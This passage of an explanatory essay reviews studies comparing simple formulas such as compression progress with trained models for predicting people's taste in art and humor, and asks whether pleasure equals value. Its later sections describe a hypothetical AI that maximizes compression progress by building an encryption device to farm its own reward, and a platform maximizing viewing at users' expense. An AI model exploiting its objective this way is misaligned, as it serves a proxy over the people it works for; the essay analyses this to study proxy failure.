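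People also differ in whether they want a joke to make sense. According to Beautiful Minds' *A Joke Is a Tiny Work of Art*, people who seek strong sensations enjoy absurd humor without a resolution, and people with more callous or manipulative personalities enjoy cruel jokes. Tschacher and Haken found no link between five broad personality traits and how funny people found the pictures overall, though 56 participants are too few to rule one out. People with the same average rating can also prefer different pictures.

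Their data limit how well a single score for each joke could predict people's ratings. Differences between the pictures accounted for about 25% of the variance in ratings, and differences in how generously people rated overall accounted for about 22%. The remaining 53% came from personal taste for particular pictures and from noise. Even a formula that predicted every picture's average rating perfectly would identify which of two random pictures a given person rated higher only about 69% of the time.

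## How do the formulas compare with models trained on human ratings?

A developer can also collect ratings, measure many properties of each item, and fit a model that predicts the ratings from those properties, without starting from a theory. These fitted models usually predict ratings better than the formulas do. López and Triesch's 597 faces give the fairest comparison, because both methods used the same networks on the same pictures. The coding score ordered 58 to 60% of random pairs correctly without using any ratings, and weights fitted to other faces' ratings raised this to 68%.

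### Thirteen features of a painting

Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, tried to predict how much a given person likes a given painting. Seven people rated 1,001 paintings each in the laboratory, and 1,359 people rated about 60 each online. The researchers kept the 13 features that best predicted the laboratory ratings. A program computed nine of them, such as contrast in brightness and the size of the largest region. For the other four, 13 people with experience in art judged how concrete, dynamic and warm each painting seemed and whether its mood was positive. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

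Weights fitted to some people's ratings also predicted the ratings of others, including the online participants. Those participants saw the same paintings, but a model with 13 weights is too small to memorize the ratings of 1,001 paintings. According to Vessel and colleagues, the model explains about 20% of the variance in ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, or to putting 65% of random pairs in the right order. With only the computed features, it did somewhat worse but still clearly beat chance. Weights for these features also transferred between the paintings and 716 photographs rated by new people, though weights fitted to paintings predicted ratings of photographs less well than weights fitted to photographs did.

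Vessel and colleagues argue that shared taste limits how well any set of image properties can predict ratings of art, but this limit applies only if the properties are weighted the same way for everyone. People can respond to the same feature in opposite ways, and Iigaya and colleagues found such differences in an online study. About 78% of people seemed to prefer scenery and impressionism, 15% abstract art and fields of color, and 7% dynamic pictures such as cubist ones. A developer would need some ratings from each person to know which weights to use.

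In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), the same group tested six more people on 1,000 paintings each. A deep neural network trained on people's ratings predicted them about as well as the weighted sum did. The researchers think more training might improve the network, but so far, limiting the model to a short list of features that people can read has reduced accuracy only slightly.

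### Beauty in networks that never learned about it

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 vision networks. Most were trained to recognize objects or solve other visual tasks, and none were trained to predict feelings. The researchers showed them 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, and a second collection of more than 500 pictures that included art, faces, buildings and landscapes. They recorded how each layer of a network responded to each picture, then fitted a weighted sum of these responses, called a readout, to people's average ratings. To test this method on new pictures, they predicted each picture's rating from a readout fitted to all the others.

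For the object-recognition networks, predicted and actual beauty ratings correlated at 0.75 on average in the first collection and 0.67 in the second. After adjusting for noise in the ratings, the researchers found that the networks explained about 57% and 61% of the variance that any model could explain. The average network's predictions were closer to the group's average ratings than 74% of individual raters were in the first collection, and closer than every rater in the second. The researchers report results from each network's best layer, which inflates them a little, but untrained networks were scored the same way and did much worse.

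Accuracy depended heavily on the type of picture. In the second collection, the correlation was 0.88 for faces but only 0.45 for art. López and Triesch got a much lower correlation for faces, 0.53, from their fitted weights, but they compared each face only with others of the same sex and ethnic group, which removes some differences that are easy to predict.

Individual taste was also harder to predict. When Conwell and colleagues fitted a separate readout to each person's ratings of about 224 photographs, the correlation for beauty averaged 0.43 and ranged from slightly below zero to 0.67 across people. People whose taste was close to the average were easier to predict.

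The most accurate model was a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. Averaged over ratings of beauty, pleasantness and arousal, it explained 87% of the explainable variance, compared with 73% for the best network that had learned from pictures alone. But CLIP may also have learned from human judgments, since Conwell and colleagues point out that internet captions may include phrases such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset". It also learned from far more pictures than most of the other networks.

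### Why a good readout doesn't support a compression formula

Twenty-two of the networks were trained on pictures without labels, and they predicted ratings as well as the networks trained with labels. This might seem to support Schmidhuber, because a network trained only to find patterns in pictures appears to predict which ones people find beautiful.

However, the ratings determined how much weight the readout gave each pattern. A readout could use up to 5,830 numbers per picture, each with its own weight. With different weights, the same networks also predicted how arousing people found each photograph, with an average correlation of 0.69 for those trained on object recognition. The pixels of a photograph also contain the information needed to recognize a beautiful scene, but that isn't evidence for a theory of beauty. Training does make the information easier to extract, which suggests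 that experience with pictures matters.

A compression formula makes a riskier prediction, because it ranks the picture with the shorter description as more beautiful before anyone has rated either one. To test this, researchers have to calculate the network's own description length for each picture and compare it with the ratings, as López and Triesch did. A readout doesn't test compression progress either, because these networks had stopped learning before they saw the rated pictures.

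One of Conwell and colleagues' comparisons even counts slightly against compression. They tested 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same 4.5 million indoor scenes but for different tasks. Some tasks were forms of autoencoding, in which a network encodes a picture and rebuilds it from the code. The networks trained to recognize objects and scenes gave the best readouts for beauty. If compressing pictures were the main way to learn what is beautiful, the autoencoders should have done better. However, training only on indoor scenes made all 24 networks less accurate than those trained on more varied pictures.

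*Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* comes closer to testing a theory. It measures efficient processing by sparsity, roughly how few of a network's units respond to a picture. For faces and figurative paintings, efficiency seemed to explain more of the variation in beauty than the picture's features did. But greater efficiency was associated with more beauty in some layers and less in others. If a researcher needs the ratings to choose a layer, the formula is a fitted model with one adjustable choice. Tang and colleagues reduced the freedom to choose by counting active units across the whole network.

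In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the painting study, Zhang and Kreiman point out that the study's model had to learn from examples that people had rated. They imagine a future model that would "grow up" with toys and Disney movies and develop preferences without being taught any. If such a model came to share human taste, that would be much better evidence for a formula than accurate predictions from a model trained on human ratings.

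### What the picture doesn't contain

In the first experiment by Vessel and colleagues, 32 people rated how much each of 148 artworks moved them, then how much each related to their own experiences or identity. This self-relevance accounted for about 28% of the variance in how much the artworks moved them. A set of image features accounted for about 8%, and the two overlapped by about 5 percentage points. A second sample of 208 people showed a similar link between self-relevance and beauty.

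The same people gave both ratings, so someone who loved a painting may have decided afterwards that it was personally relevant. The experiment with personalized pictures avoids this problem because each picture made for one person was also shown to a matched partner for comparison. For example, one participant had described a memorable vacation in Helsinki. Both that participant and a partner with no particular link to the city saw a colorful picture of a landmark there.

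People rated the pictures made for them about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect is modest, since someone would rate a random picture made for them above a random one made for their partner only about 58% of the time. It was still enough to make computer-generated pictures as appealing as real artworks. Familiarity explained only a small part of the link between self-relevance and appeal. Pictures based on memories or identity were clearly more appealing than generic ones. Those based on everyday activities were not, but there were few of them.

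A formula that takes only the picture as input gives both partners the same score, so it can't explain this difference. It would also need information about the viewer's life. Giving each person their own feature weights would help only if the features included every place, dish or animal that might matter to someone. John O'Doherty, who worked on the painting study, suggests in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the unexplained part of people's taste may come from a painting's meaning and the viewer's past. He adds that finding out would take a detailed study of each person, and the results might not carry over to others.

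Compression progress depends on the viewer, so it could in principle differ between the partners. Vessel and colleagues suggest that people's knowledge of themselves is central to their model of the world, so learning something about themselves resolves more uncertainty. But it isn't obvious what someone learns about themselves from a stylized picture of a place they remember. To calculate that person's compression progress, a developer would need to know their memories, and a developer with that much information might not need the formula.

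### Ranking cartoon captions

The best data on humor come from *The New Yorker*, which prints a cartoon without a caption every week and invites readers to write one. Other readers rate the entries as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *Humor in AI* (2024) presents more than 250 million of these ratings on 2.2 million captions, or about 110 per caption. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) describes three tests for AI that Jack Hessel and colleagues created from the contest in 2023. A model had to match captions to cartoons, pick the funnier of two captions, and explain the joke.

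Early models were poor at picking the funnier of two captions. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, versions of GPT-4 got about 67%, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 70%. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) then trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. In the easier pairs, one caption ranked in the top ten and the other between 1,000th and 1,009th. In the harder pairs, one ranked in the 30s and the other in the low 300s.

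| Who chose | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions and examples | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o trained on readers' votes | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five humor experts, on average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-authored the study. The experts judged captions for only 50 cartoons, so their scores could be off by several points. But the trained model is about as good as a typical expert at predicting what these readers find funny.

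Understanding the jokes was not the main obstacle. A humor expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, captured the joke. Giving these explanations to GPT-4o without further training raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues also told models to judge in one of nine roles, including a lawyer, a literature student and Mankoff. The best role added three points for GPT-4o on a test of 200 pairs, which could easily be luck. Training on votes helped much more. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* also separates understanding a joke from sharing an audience's taste, and finds that models good at other kinds of reasoning tend to understand jokes better.

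Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models would probably rank captions better without special training, but they might still not share people's sense of humor. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models play 9,894 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity, choosing the funniest of ten cards in each round. All five matched people's choices only modestly more often than chance. They agreed with one another much more than with people, partly because they favored cards in certain positions on the list.

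Researchers still use the caption test. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) applies it to models trained to make creative associations, and *Anamnesis* (2026) applies it to models that simulate survey respondents with particular life stories. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) uses incongruity-resolution theory to guide a model's training rather than to score jokes.

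The pun formulas in their current form can't score these captions, because part of the joke is in the drawing. One cartoon shows a hot-dog vendor on top of a pyramid. To choose between a caption about grill marks that look like hieroglyphs and one about kosher food, a judge has to know about Egyptian writing and the biblical story of Exodus, and predict which joke the magazine's readers would prefer. Even when jokes had no pictures, Xie and colleagues' trained classifier recognized them far better than entropy and surprisal did.

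### The results side by side

The table converts correlations to random pairs as before. The caption pairs were not random, so their percentages are comparable only with each other.

| Predictor | Domain | What it predicted | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | New items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score (López and Triesch) | Faces | Average attractiveness | 0.25 to 0.31 | 58 to 60% | Yes |
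| Fitted weights, same networks (López and Triesch) | Faces | Average attractiveness | 0.53 | 68% | Yes |
| Surprise and uncertainty (Cheung and colleagues) | Chords | Average pleasantness | About 0.37 | 62% | No |
| Distinctiveness (He and colleagues) | Puns | Average funniness | 0.27 to 0.41 | 59 to 64% | Partly |
| Ease and learning (Brielmann and colleagues) | Dog images | One person's liking | 0.65 | 73% | Unclear |
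| Thirteen features (Iigaya and colleagues) | Paintings | One person's liking | About 0.45 | 65% | Yes |
| Network readout (Conwell and colleagues) | Photographs | Average beauty | 0.75 | 77% | Yes |
| Network readout (Conwell and colleagues) | Photographs | One person's beauty ratings | 0.43 | 64% | Yes |
| Network readout (Conwell and colleagues) | Art | Average beauty | 0.45 | 65% | Yes |
| Self-relevance (Vessel and colleagues) | Artworks | One person's liking | About 0.53 | 68% | No |
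| GPT-4o trained on votes (Zhou and colleagues) | Captions, far apart in rank | Readers' preference | – | 82% | Yes |
| GPT-4o trained on votes (Zhou and colleagues) | Captions, closer in rank | Readers' preference | – | 63% | Yes |

Models trained on human ratings outperform the formulas most when predicting average ratings of photographs. When predicting one person's taste in photographs or paintings, even the trained models rank only about two-thirds of pairs correctly.

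### What a formula still offers

A formula with few adjustable numbers can be informative even when it predicts poorly. The coding score uses no beauty ratings, so its weak correlation shows that compressibility is only a small part of what makes a face attractive. A readout with thousands of weights, however, might fail because it had too few ratings or used the wrong layer or network.

A formula also proposes a reason for people's judgments. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting people's evaluations and explaining how people form them. It describes a 2004 study that trained a program to tell professionals' photographs from those of home users. The labels recorded who took each picture, not how beautiful anyone found it. A fitted model learns whatever its labels measure. Its accuracy on similar labels won't reveal that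 they measure the wrong thing, whereas a formula at least shows what it rewards.

Formulas could be most useful for material that nobody has rated. Conwell and colleagues fitted readouts to beauty ratings in one collection and tested them on the other. Readouts fitted to one set of landscapes predicted ratings of the other set with a correlation of about 0.46. A readout fitted to landscapes in the second collection predicted ratings of the more varied photographs in the first with a correlation of 0.31, and one fitted to faces reached only 0.06. So a readout can lose most of its accuracy when the subject changes. The coding score reached about 0.3 on faces without being fitted to any ratings, though this comparison is rough because the pictures differ.

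A formula may still be unreliable on new material. López and Triesch tested their score only on faces, and the studies of chords used Western music. A developer could check whether the coding score helps on new material by adding it to a fitted model as a feature, then testing the model with and without it on kinds of pictures that were missing from the training data. If the score improved those predictions, it would be worth including even though it predicts poorly on its own.

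## Is what pleases people the same as what they value?

If a formula perfectly predicted each person's ratings of beauty and funniness, a developer could use it to know what people would enjoy. But people don't want more of everything they enjoy, and they care about some things they will never experience.

Momentary pleasure is how good something feels at the time. Choice is which option a person takes. Considered approval is what they endorse after thinking it over. Valuing something for its own sake means caring about it apart from anything it brings, including pleasure. These four often occur together, but the table gives examples in which one occurs without another.

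| | Art | Humor |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary pleasure | Someone enjoys an action film while it lasts | Someone laughs at a cruel joke about a colleague |
| Choice | They put on another action film and leave the documentary for later | They play the comedian's next clip |
| Considered approval | They think the documentary would have been a better use of the evening | They wish they hadn't laughed and won't repeat the joke |
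| Valuing for its own sake | They want a medieval fresco to survive, though they will never see it | They want their friends to be really amused by them, and would hate to be fooled by polite laughter |

Ratings of beauty and funniness mostly measure the first of these, so a formula that predicted these ratings perfectly could still be wrong about the other three.

### Laughing at a joke and disowning it

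People can find disparaging humor, which belittles a person or group, funny and still disapprove of it. Bartolo, Ballotta and colleagues (2021), in *Uncover the Offensive Side of Disparagement Humor*, give the example of an engineer whose boss asks him to sweep the floor on his first day. He protests that he is an engineer, so the boss offers to show him how a broom works. Thirty people rated 20 disparaging jokes as both funnier and more offensive than neutral sentences. Insults without a joke offended them more than the jokes did. This difference may not mean that humor softens an insult, because the researchers had selected the material on a single scale from "very offensive" to "very funny", which excluded jokes that people found mainly offensive.

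People also laugh at behavior they condemn. About three in five of the readers who laughed at McGraw and Warren's stories about improper behavior called the behavior wrong. However, a reader can condemn a character without regretting having laughed.

Monteith and Voils (1998), in *Proneness to Prejudiced Responses*, came closer to testing whether people disown their reactions. They asked people with little prejudice how far their likely responses to Black people differed from the responses they thought they should have. The participants later rated jokes about Black people, some while heavily distracted. Those who had reported a large gap rated the jokes more favorably when distracted, while those with a small gap rated them equally unfavorably either way. A formula fitted to the first group's quick reactions would predict a taste they reject when they have time to think. However, the undistracted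 participants may have been just as amused but hidden it better.

A measure of funniness can't settle whether someone should hear a sexist joke, because people object to its sexism whether or not it is funny. In McLatchie and Thomae (2023), *Sexist jokes don’t appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, 530 men each read five jokes that were either mostly sexist or mostly not. In the first of two experiments, the men rated the mostly sexist set 3.97 for funniness on a seven-point scale and the other set 3.81, but they rated the first set much more sexist (5.05 against 3.63). The researchers had wanted the sets to be equally funny, so the similar scores aren't a discovery about sexist humor, but they do show that two sets of jokes can be rated almost equally funny while differing in something many people care about.

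McLatchie and Thomae ran experiments to check an earlier finding that sexist jokes make men who are hostile to women more willing to imagine committing rape. They found no such effect. Their data and the original study's, taken together, were about 25 times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did. People can still object that the jokes demean women, whether or not the jokes change anyone's behavior.

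A joke may affect people other than those who enjoy it. Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, showed 384 people one of two short clips by the same comedian. People in a pilot study had found the clips about equally funny, but one far more sexist. The sexist clip slightly reduced women's interest in taking a leadership role and did not affect men's. It did not substantially change how far people endorsed paternalistic views of women. Weber and colleagues add that earlier studies consistently found that people more hostile to women find sexist jokes funnier. A formula that perfectly predicted what each person finds funny would therefore recommend more sexist jokes to people who are more hostile to women.

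Asking people how they would react doesn't reliably reveal their values either. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* describes research in which people who imagined hearing a racist comment predicted stronger reactions than people who heard one actually had.

### What people choose and what they say they want

Choices are easier to collect than ratings, and online platforms record them constantly. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, significantly longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films. They wanted to be people who watch documentaries, which would not be clear from what they watched first, but they were less eager to see them than their orders alone would suggest.

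Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips to illustrate the problem. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may hope the host will move it. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

In their model, a person looks through a stream of items, such as videos. Each item is worth v on average and costs W in time that the person could have spent elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the person still wants more on reflection. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them. But each item also has a probability p of drawing them into the next one before they can decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". If the person visits the platform at all, the averages are

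items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |

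A platform that maximizes viewing will choose the fifth row, where the person gets nothing out of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any values of v, W and q, as long as the platform changes only p and people would use it at all. The platform could also reach 20 items by holding people's real interest for longer. With q = 0.95 and no moreishness, the person views 20 items and gets a net value of 20. Both visits are the same length, so the platform can't tell from the length whether it extended the visit through moreishness or real interest.

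Moreishness isn't always bad. A catchy chorus may make a song both harder to turn off and better. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when moreish items are also more valuable, some moreishness can help people, though maximizing viewing time still leaves them with no benefit. Their result depends on treating people's reflective preferences as their real ones. Someone who thinks all pleasure counts could object that the pleasure of eating the last handful of chips has value too.

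Learning could leave people wanting more in the same way. A puzzle game that delivers a small discovery every minute might keep someone playing until three in the morning. The player would be making real compression progress but might still wish they had gone to bed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. The algorithm favored tweets with high predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent on the tweet. The users then saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

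Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the latest ones, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Its tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). They also made readers slightly happier (by 0.12), so a measure of pleasure alone would have favored the algorithm.

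Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each user had said they wanted most. This selection contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users had judged about twenty tweets in quick succession, and someone who likes each attack on their opponents may still regret living in a country where everyone reads them. The pool was also small, and the algorithm had supplied half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the selection became much less hostile and still included tweets from the other side.

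### Understanding as an end in itself

People seldom regret having understood something, so on reflection they are more likely to endorse the pleasure of learning than most other pleasures. They also pursue knowledge they have no use for, as Liquin's participants did when they worked for the answers to trivia questions. And many people would rather find out that their partner is having an affair than remain happily deceived, which suggests that they value understanding for more than the pleasure it gives.

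Schmidhuber justifies curiosity by its usefulness. When external rewards are rare, an agent with a built-in drive to learn should find them sooner, because a better explanation of the past helps it solve later problems. He admits that this argument ignores cases in which curiosity is harmful. Even if people are curious because curiosity helped their ancestors, they can still want knowledge for its own sake, just as parents love their children for who they are, not for carrying their genes.

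Compression progress measures an aspect of understanding that pleasure doesn't. A drug that causes a feeling of insight without any discovery may delight the person who takes it, but it saves them no bits. However, the measure doesn't distinguish important knowledge from trivia. A woman whose brother is missing may learn from a phone call that he is alive. If she had thought the odds were even, the news gives her only one bit of information. She could save hundreds of bits by working out the wallpaper's pattern while she waits for the call.

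### One principle or many?

In *Fun Theory*, a series of essays completed in January 2009, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what would make life enjoyable for people whose needs were all easily met. He presents the series as part of a broader argument that human values have many parts, which no simple principle generates. Learning is one of those parts, and an overview, also called *Fun Theory*, includes keeping people's curiosity and love of learning intact among its aims. But the rule that people need new experiences, preferably ones that teach them something, quoted in *Life should contain novelty*, is only one of his 31 "laws of fun". Other essays in the series deal with bodily experience, living by one's own strength and involvement with other people.

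Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes novelty much as Schmidhuber does, as something with more to learn. But Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't get bored with basic processes, such as breathing, or with their most fundamental commitments, such as caring about other minds. They should look for novelty in the activities in between. If people valued only compression progress, a father who could predict everything his daughter did would have no reason to spend time with her.

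Yudkowsky also argues that leaving out a single value can ruin the rest. An AI with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. One critic replies that boredom isn't special, because any efficient searcher has to keep exploring, and even fruit flies do. But a searcher that explores only to find something better can stop once it has found the best option, while people who have found their favorite song still want to hear others.

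To claim that human values are complex is to claim that they have no short description. On this view, looking for a simple formula for them is like looking for a very short program that prints *Hamlet*. A defender of a single principle can answer that complex results often have simple causes, as the digits of pi do. In Schmidhuber's account, taste depends on the observer's senses, knowledge and way of learning, so one rule could produce endlessly different preferences in different people. A list of 31 laws might then be accurate but still reducible to a simpler rule, like tables of planetary positions before Newton.

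This is a fair reply about differences in artistic taste. It works less well for values in general, because Schmidhuber sets aside external rewards such as a hot bath. He counts the praise and money that artists want among them, and writes that the real goal of many thinking systems is to solve problems set from outside, not just to satisfy their curiosity. Each external reward needs its own description and its own weight relative to learning, so compression progress is one of many parts of his full account of what an agent wants.

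A defender could try to derive the other rewards from compression too. They would have to explain, without adding a separate term for love, why the woman cares more about her brother than about the wallpaper. If they explain it by her history with him, the rule stays short, but the developer still needs a long description of her life to predict what she wants.

### What a model of taste could supply

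An accurate model of taste would still help a developer model values, because people care about enjoying themselves. From a thousand jokes, it could pick the fifty that a particular person is most likely to find funny. If a learning-based formula proved accurate, it could also estimate which books would teach that person something and which would bore them.

A model that predicts what pleases people could also help developers find out what else they value. If the model predicts that someone will love a joke, and they laugh but later ask not to hear others like it, something besides funniness matters to them, and the developer can ask what it is. Without a good prediction of the laugh, the developer would have trouble telling this objection from ordinary dislike.

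But the model could not show how much a laugh matters compared with the hurt it causes the joke's target, who may not be among the raters. It also could not show whether a person would rather be comforted or told the truth. And if someone wants to preserve a fresco they will never see, they have no experience of it to rate. Developers would have to learn about these values from people's reasons and considered judgments, including those of people outside the audience.

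## What happens when an AI maximizes compression progress?

A program that ranks songs by a formula can only choose among existing songs. An AI system whose goal is compression progress could also make things, and it would make whatever brought it the most progress. At a conference in 2009, Yudkowsky described what such a system might make.

### The encryption device

On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit, a New York conference on the future of AI. By Yudkowsky's later account, Schmidhuber proposed the gain in compression as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied during the questions that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts a long run of ones with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

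The encrypted message looks random, so the AI has to record every bit of it. Once the AI has the key, it can replace that record with a short note that the message is a run of ones, encrypted with this key. The device then starts again with a new key. According to Schmidhuber, his agents are supposed to ignore noise, which they don't expect ever to compress, and look for data that they can't compress yet but expect to compress after more learning. The encrypted message is the second kind of data, because the AI knows from experience that a key will follow. By the formula, the AI's progress is real, so it isn't cheating by tampering with its reward.

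Yudkowsky may have overstated what Schmidhuber proposed. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* gives the talk's title as "The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity and Creativity". Discover's coverage has a longer title that adds art, science, music and humor. Neither title mentions morality or a complete goal for an AI, and Schmidhuber's published agents pursue external rewards as well as compression progress.

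However, the problem remains when the agent also receives external rewards. If it adds the two kinds of reward, as in Schmidhuber's example, a device that saves a million bits will outweigh any external reward worth less than a million. Schmidhuber also writes that agents with no external reward to gain try to maximize interestingness alone. The counterexample therefore applies to his published design, whether or not he recommended it as a moral principle.

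### A million bits from a short seed

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) works through a similar case that Steve Rayhawk suggested. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a random starting number, called the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. Here, an n-bit seed produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits.

If n is 20, the sequence has 1,048,576 bits, and an agent that sees no pattern in it has to store them all. Once the agent learns the seed, it needs to store only those 20 bits and the generator's program, whose length doesn't depend on n. This saves about a million bits, and each bit added to the seed doubles the saving. The joke about the "Four Big F's" saved seven bits in the invented numbers used earlier, so by this measure learning the seed should be about 150,000 times as much fun, yet hardly anyone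 would find it interesting.

*Looks* shows that the size of the saving depends on how the agent counts running time and on which programs it can find. The table applies this analysis to the 20-bit seed and omits the length of the generator's program.

| Agent | Cost before learning the seed | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't search for the seed | 1,048,576 bits | 20 bits | About a million bits |
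| Can search, and running time is free | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| Can search, and each doubling of running time costs one bit | About 24 bits | About 20 bits | About 4 bits |

If running time isn't counted, the agent can describe the sequence briefly before it learns the seed. It stores roughly the first 20 bits and an instruction to try every seed until one produces them. This takes about as many bits as the seed, so learning the seed barely shortens the description.

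The second and third rows require an agent that can carry out the search for the seed. Any computer can try a million seeds, but a 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and testing them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. A generator could still easily expand one of those seeds into a terabyte of data. As Looks points out, compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't search for a seed of that length.

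Ignoring running time would also fail to count progress that people do value. A program that contains the rules of chess and searches every possible game describes perfect play in very few bits. By that measure, a player who already knows the rules has nothing left to learn about strategy, and a mathematician who knows the axioms gains nothing from a proof.

Rayhawk's counterexample is much stronger against compression progress as a goal for an AI than against it as a theory of what interests people. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second, so a viewer might take in a million bits of static in ten seconds. But nobody can run the generator in their head, so knowing the seed would not shorten the viewer's record. A defender could say that the theory correctly predicts boredom here. A fairer test would use a sequence people can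 memorize and a rule they can apply. The order of a shuffled deck of cards takes about 226 bits to record, and someone who had memorized it might be delighted to learn that a simple rule produces it.

### Which bits matter?

To exclude such cases, Looks proposes weighted compression progress:

interest = w₁ × b₁ + w₂ × b₂ + …

Each b is the number of bits saved on one kind of data, and each w is that kind's importance. Rayhawk's sequence gets a weight of zero, while books and images of faces get positive weights. Looks considers this formula less elegant than the original but perhaps more practical.

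If a developer weights compression progress by how much a person cares about its subject, most of the information about human values is in the weights. For example, when a woman learns by phone that her missing brother is alive, the call saves her one bit, while the pattern in her wallpaper might save her 300. For the call to count for more, its weight has to be over 300 times the wallpaper's. Compression doesn't determine that ratio, so the developer would have to find out how much she cares about her brother.

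If every item can have its own weight, the formula fits almost any preferences, because the developer can set each weight to the value a person places on the item divided by the number of bits it saves. The formula then rules out only interest in items that save no bits, such as an old song in which the listener no longer finds anything new.

Weighting broad kinds of data would leave more for compression to explain, but it would also let the encryption device work again. Suppose the developer gives weight to faces but not to random bits. A system could keep 1,024 portraits and show them in an order that depends on a secret seed. Each portrait then takes ten bits to record, so revealing the seed after 100,000 portraits saves about a million bits, all of which count because they come from pictures of faces. To rule this out, the developer would have to specify what interests people about faces,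 which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

Looks also argues that the timing of the progress matters. People often discount rewards hyperbolically, valuing a reward r that comes after a delay t at about r/(1 + t). Suppose a reader can turn to the last page of a detective novel for 10 units of pleasure now, or read the whole book and get 30 units in five hours. The later pleasure is worth only 30/6, or 5, now, so the reader turns to the last page. A day earlier, the same reader would have valued the two pleasures at 10/25 and 30/30, and planned to read the whole book. Looks suggests that people get the most aesthetic pleasure from works that stop them from taking the reward too soon, as a film in a cinema does. No experiment on art supports this conjecture, but if it is right, even a correctly weighted total would leave out something that people enjoy.

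### When a good correlation stops helping

The encryption device shows how a formula can do well on ordinary things and fail on extraordinary ones. To see how this happens, split each item's score into two parts:

S = V + E

Suppose an item's score is V + E, where V is its value to people and E is the error, meaning everything else that raises or lowers the score. If V and E are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of E is three times that of V, the score correlates with value at 0.5. This is higher than the coding score's correlation for faces.

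On average, an item that scores z standard deviations above the mean is 0.5 × z standard deviations above the mean in value. The best-scoring of 100 random items typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its value is about 1.25 above. Searching more items still raises the value of the one selected, but only by half as many standard deviations as it raises the score.

Now suppose one item in 10,000 has an error larger than any ordinary score, and is of average value to people. A study that samples 1,000 items has a 90% chance of including none of these, so it would probably still find a correlation of about 0.5. The table shows the average value of the best-scoring item, in standard deviations above the mean.

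| Items searched | Ordinary errors only | With one freak item in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.00 |

With freak items, a wider search eventually makes the result worse. A system that searches a million items will almost certainly find and choose a freak, which is no better for people than a random pick. People can also end up worse off than with a random pick. If the system has 100 hours, and the device saves more bits per hour than science does, it will spend all of them on the device and none on science.

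There are conditions under which a proxy doesn't fail. Suppose that the score never differs from the true value by more than ε, on any option the system could choose. The option it chooses, C, scores at least as high as the truly best option, B. It follows that

V(C) ≥ S(C) − ε ≥ S(B) − ε ≥ V(B) − 2ε

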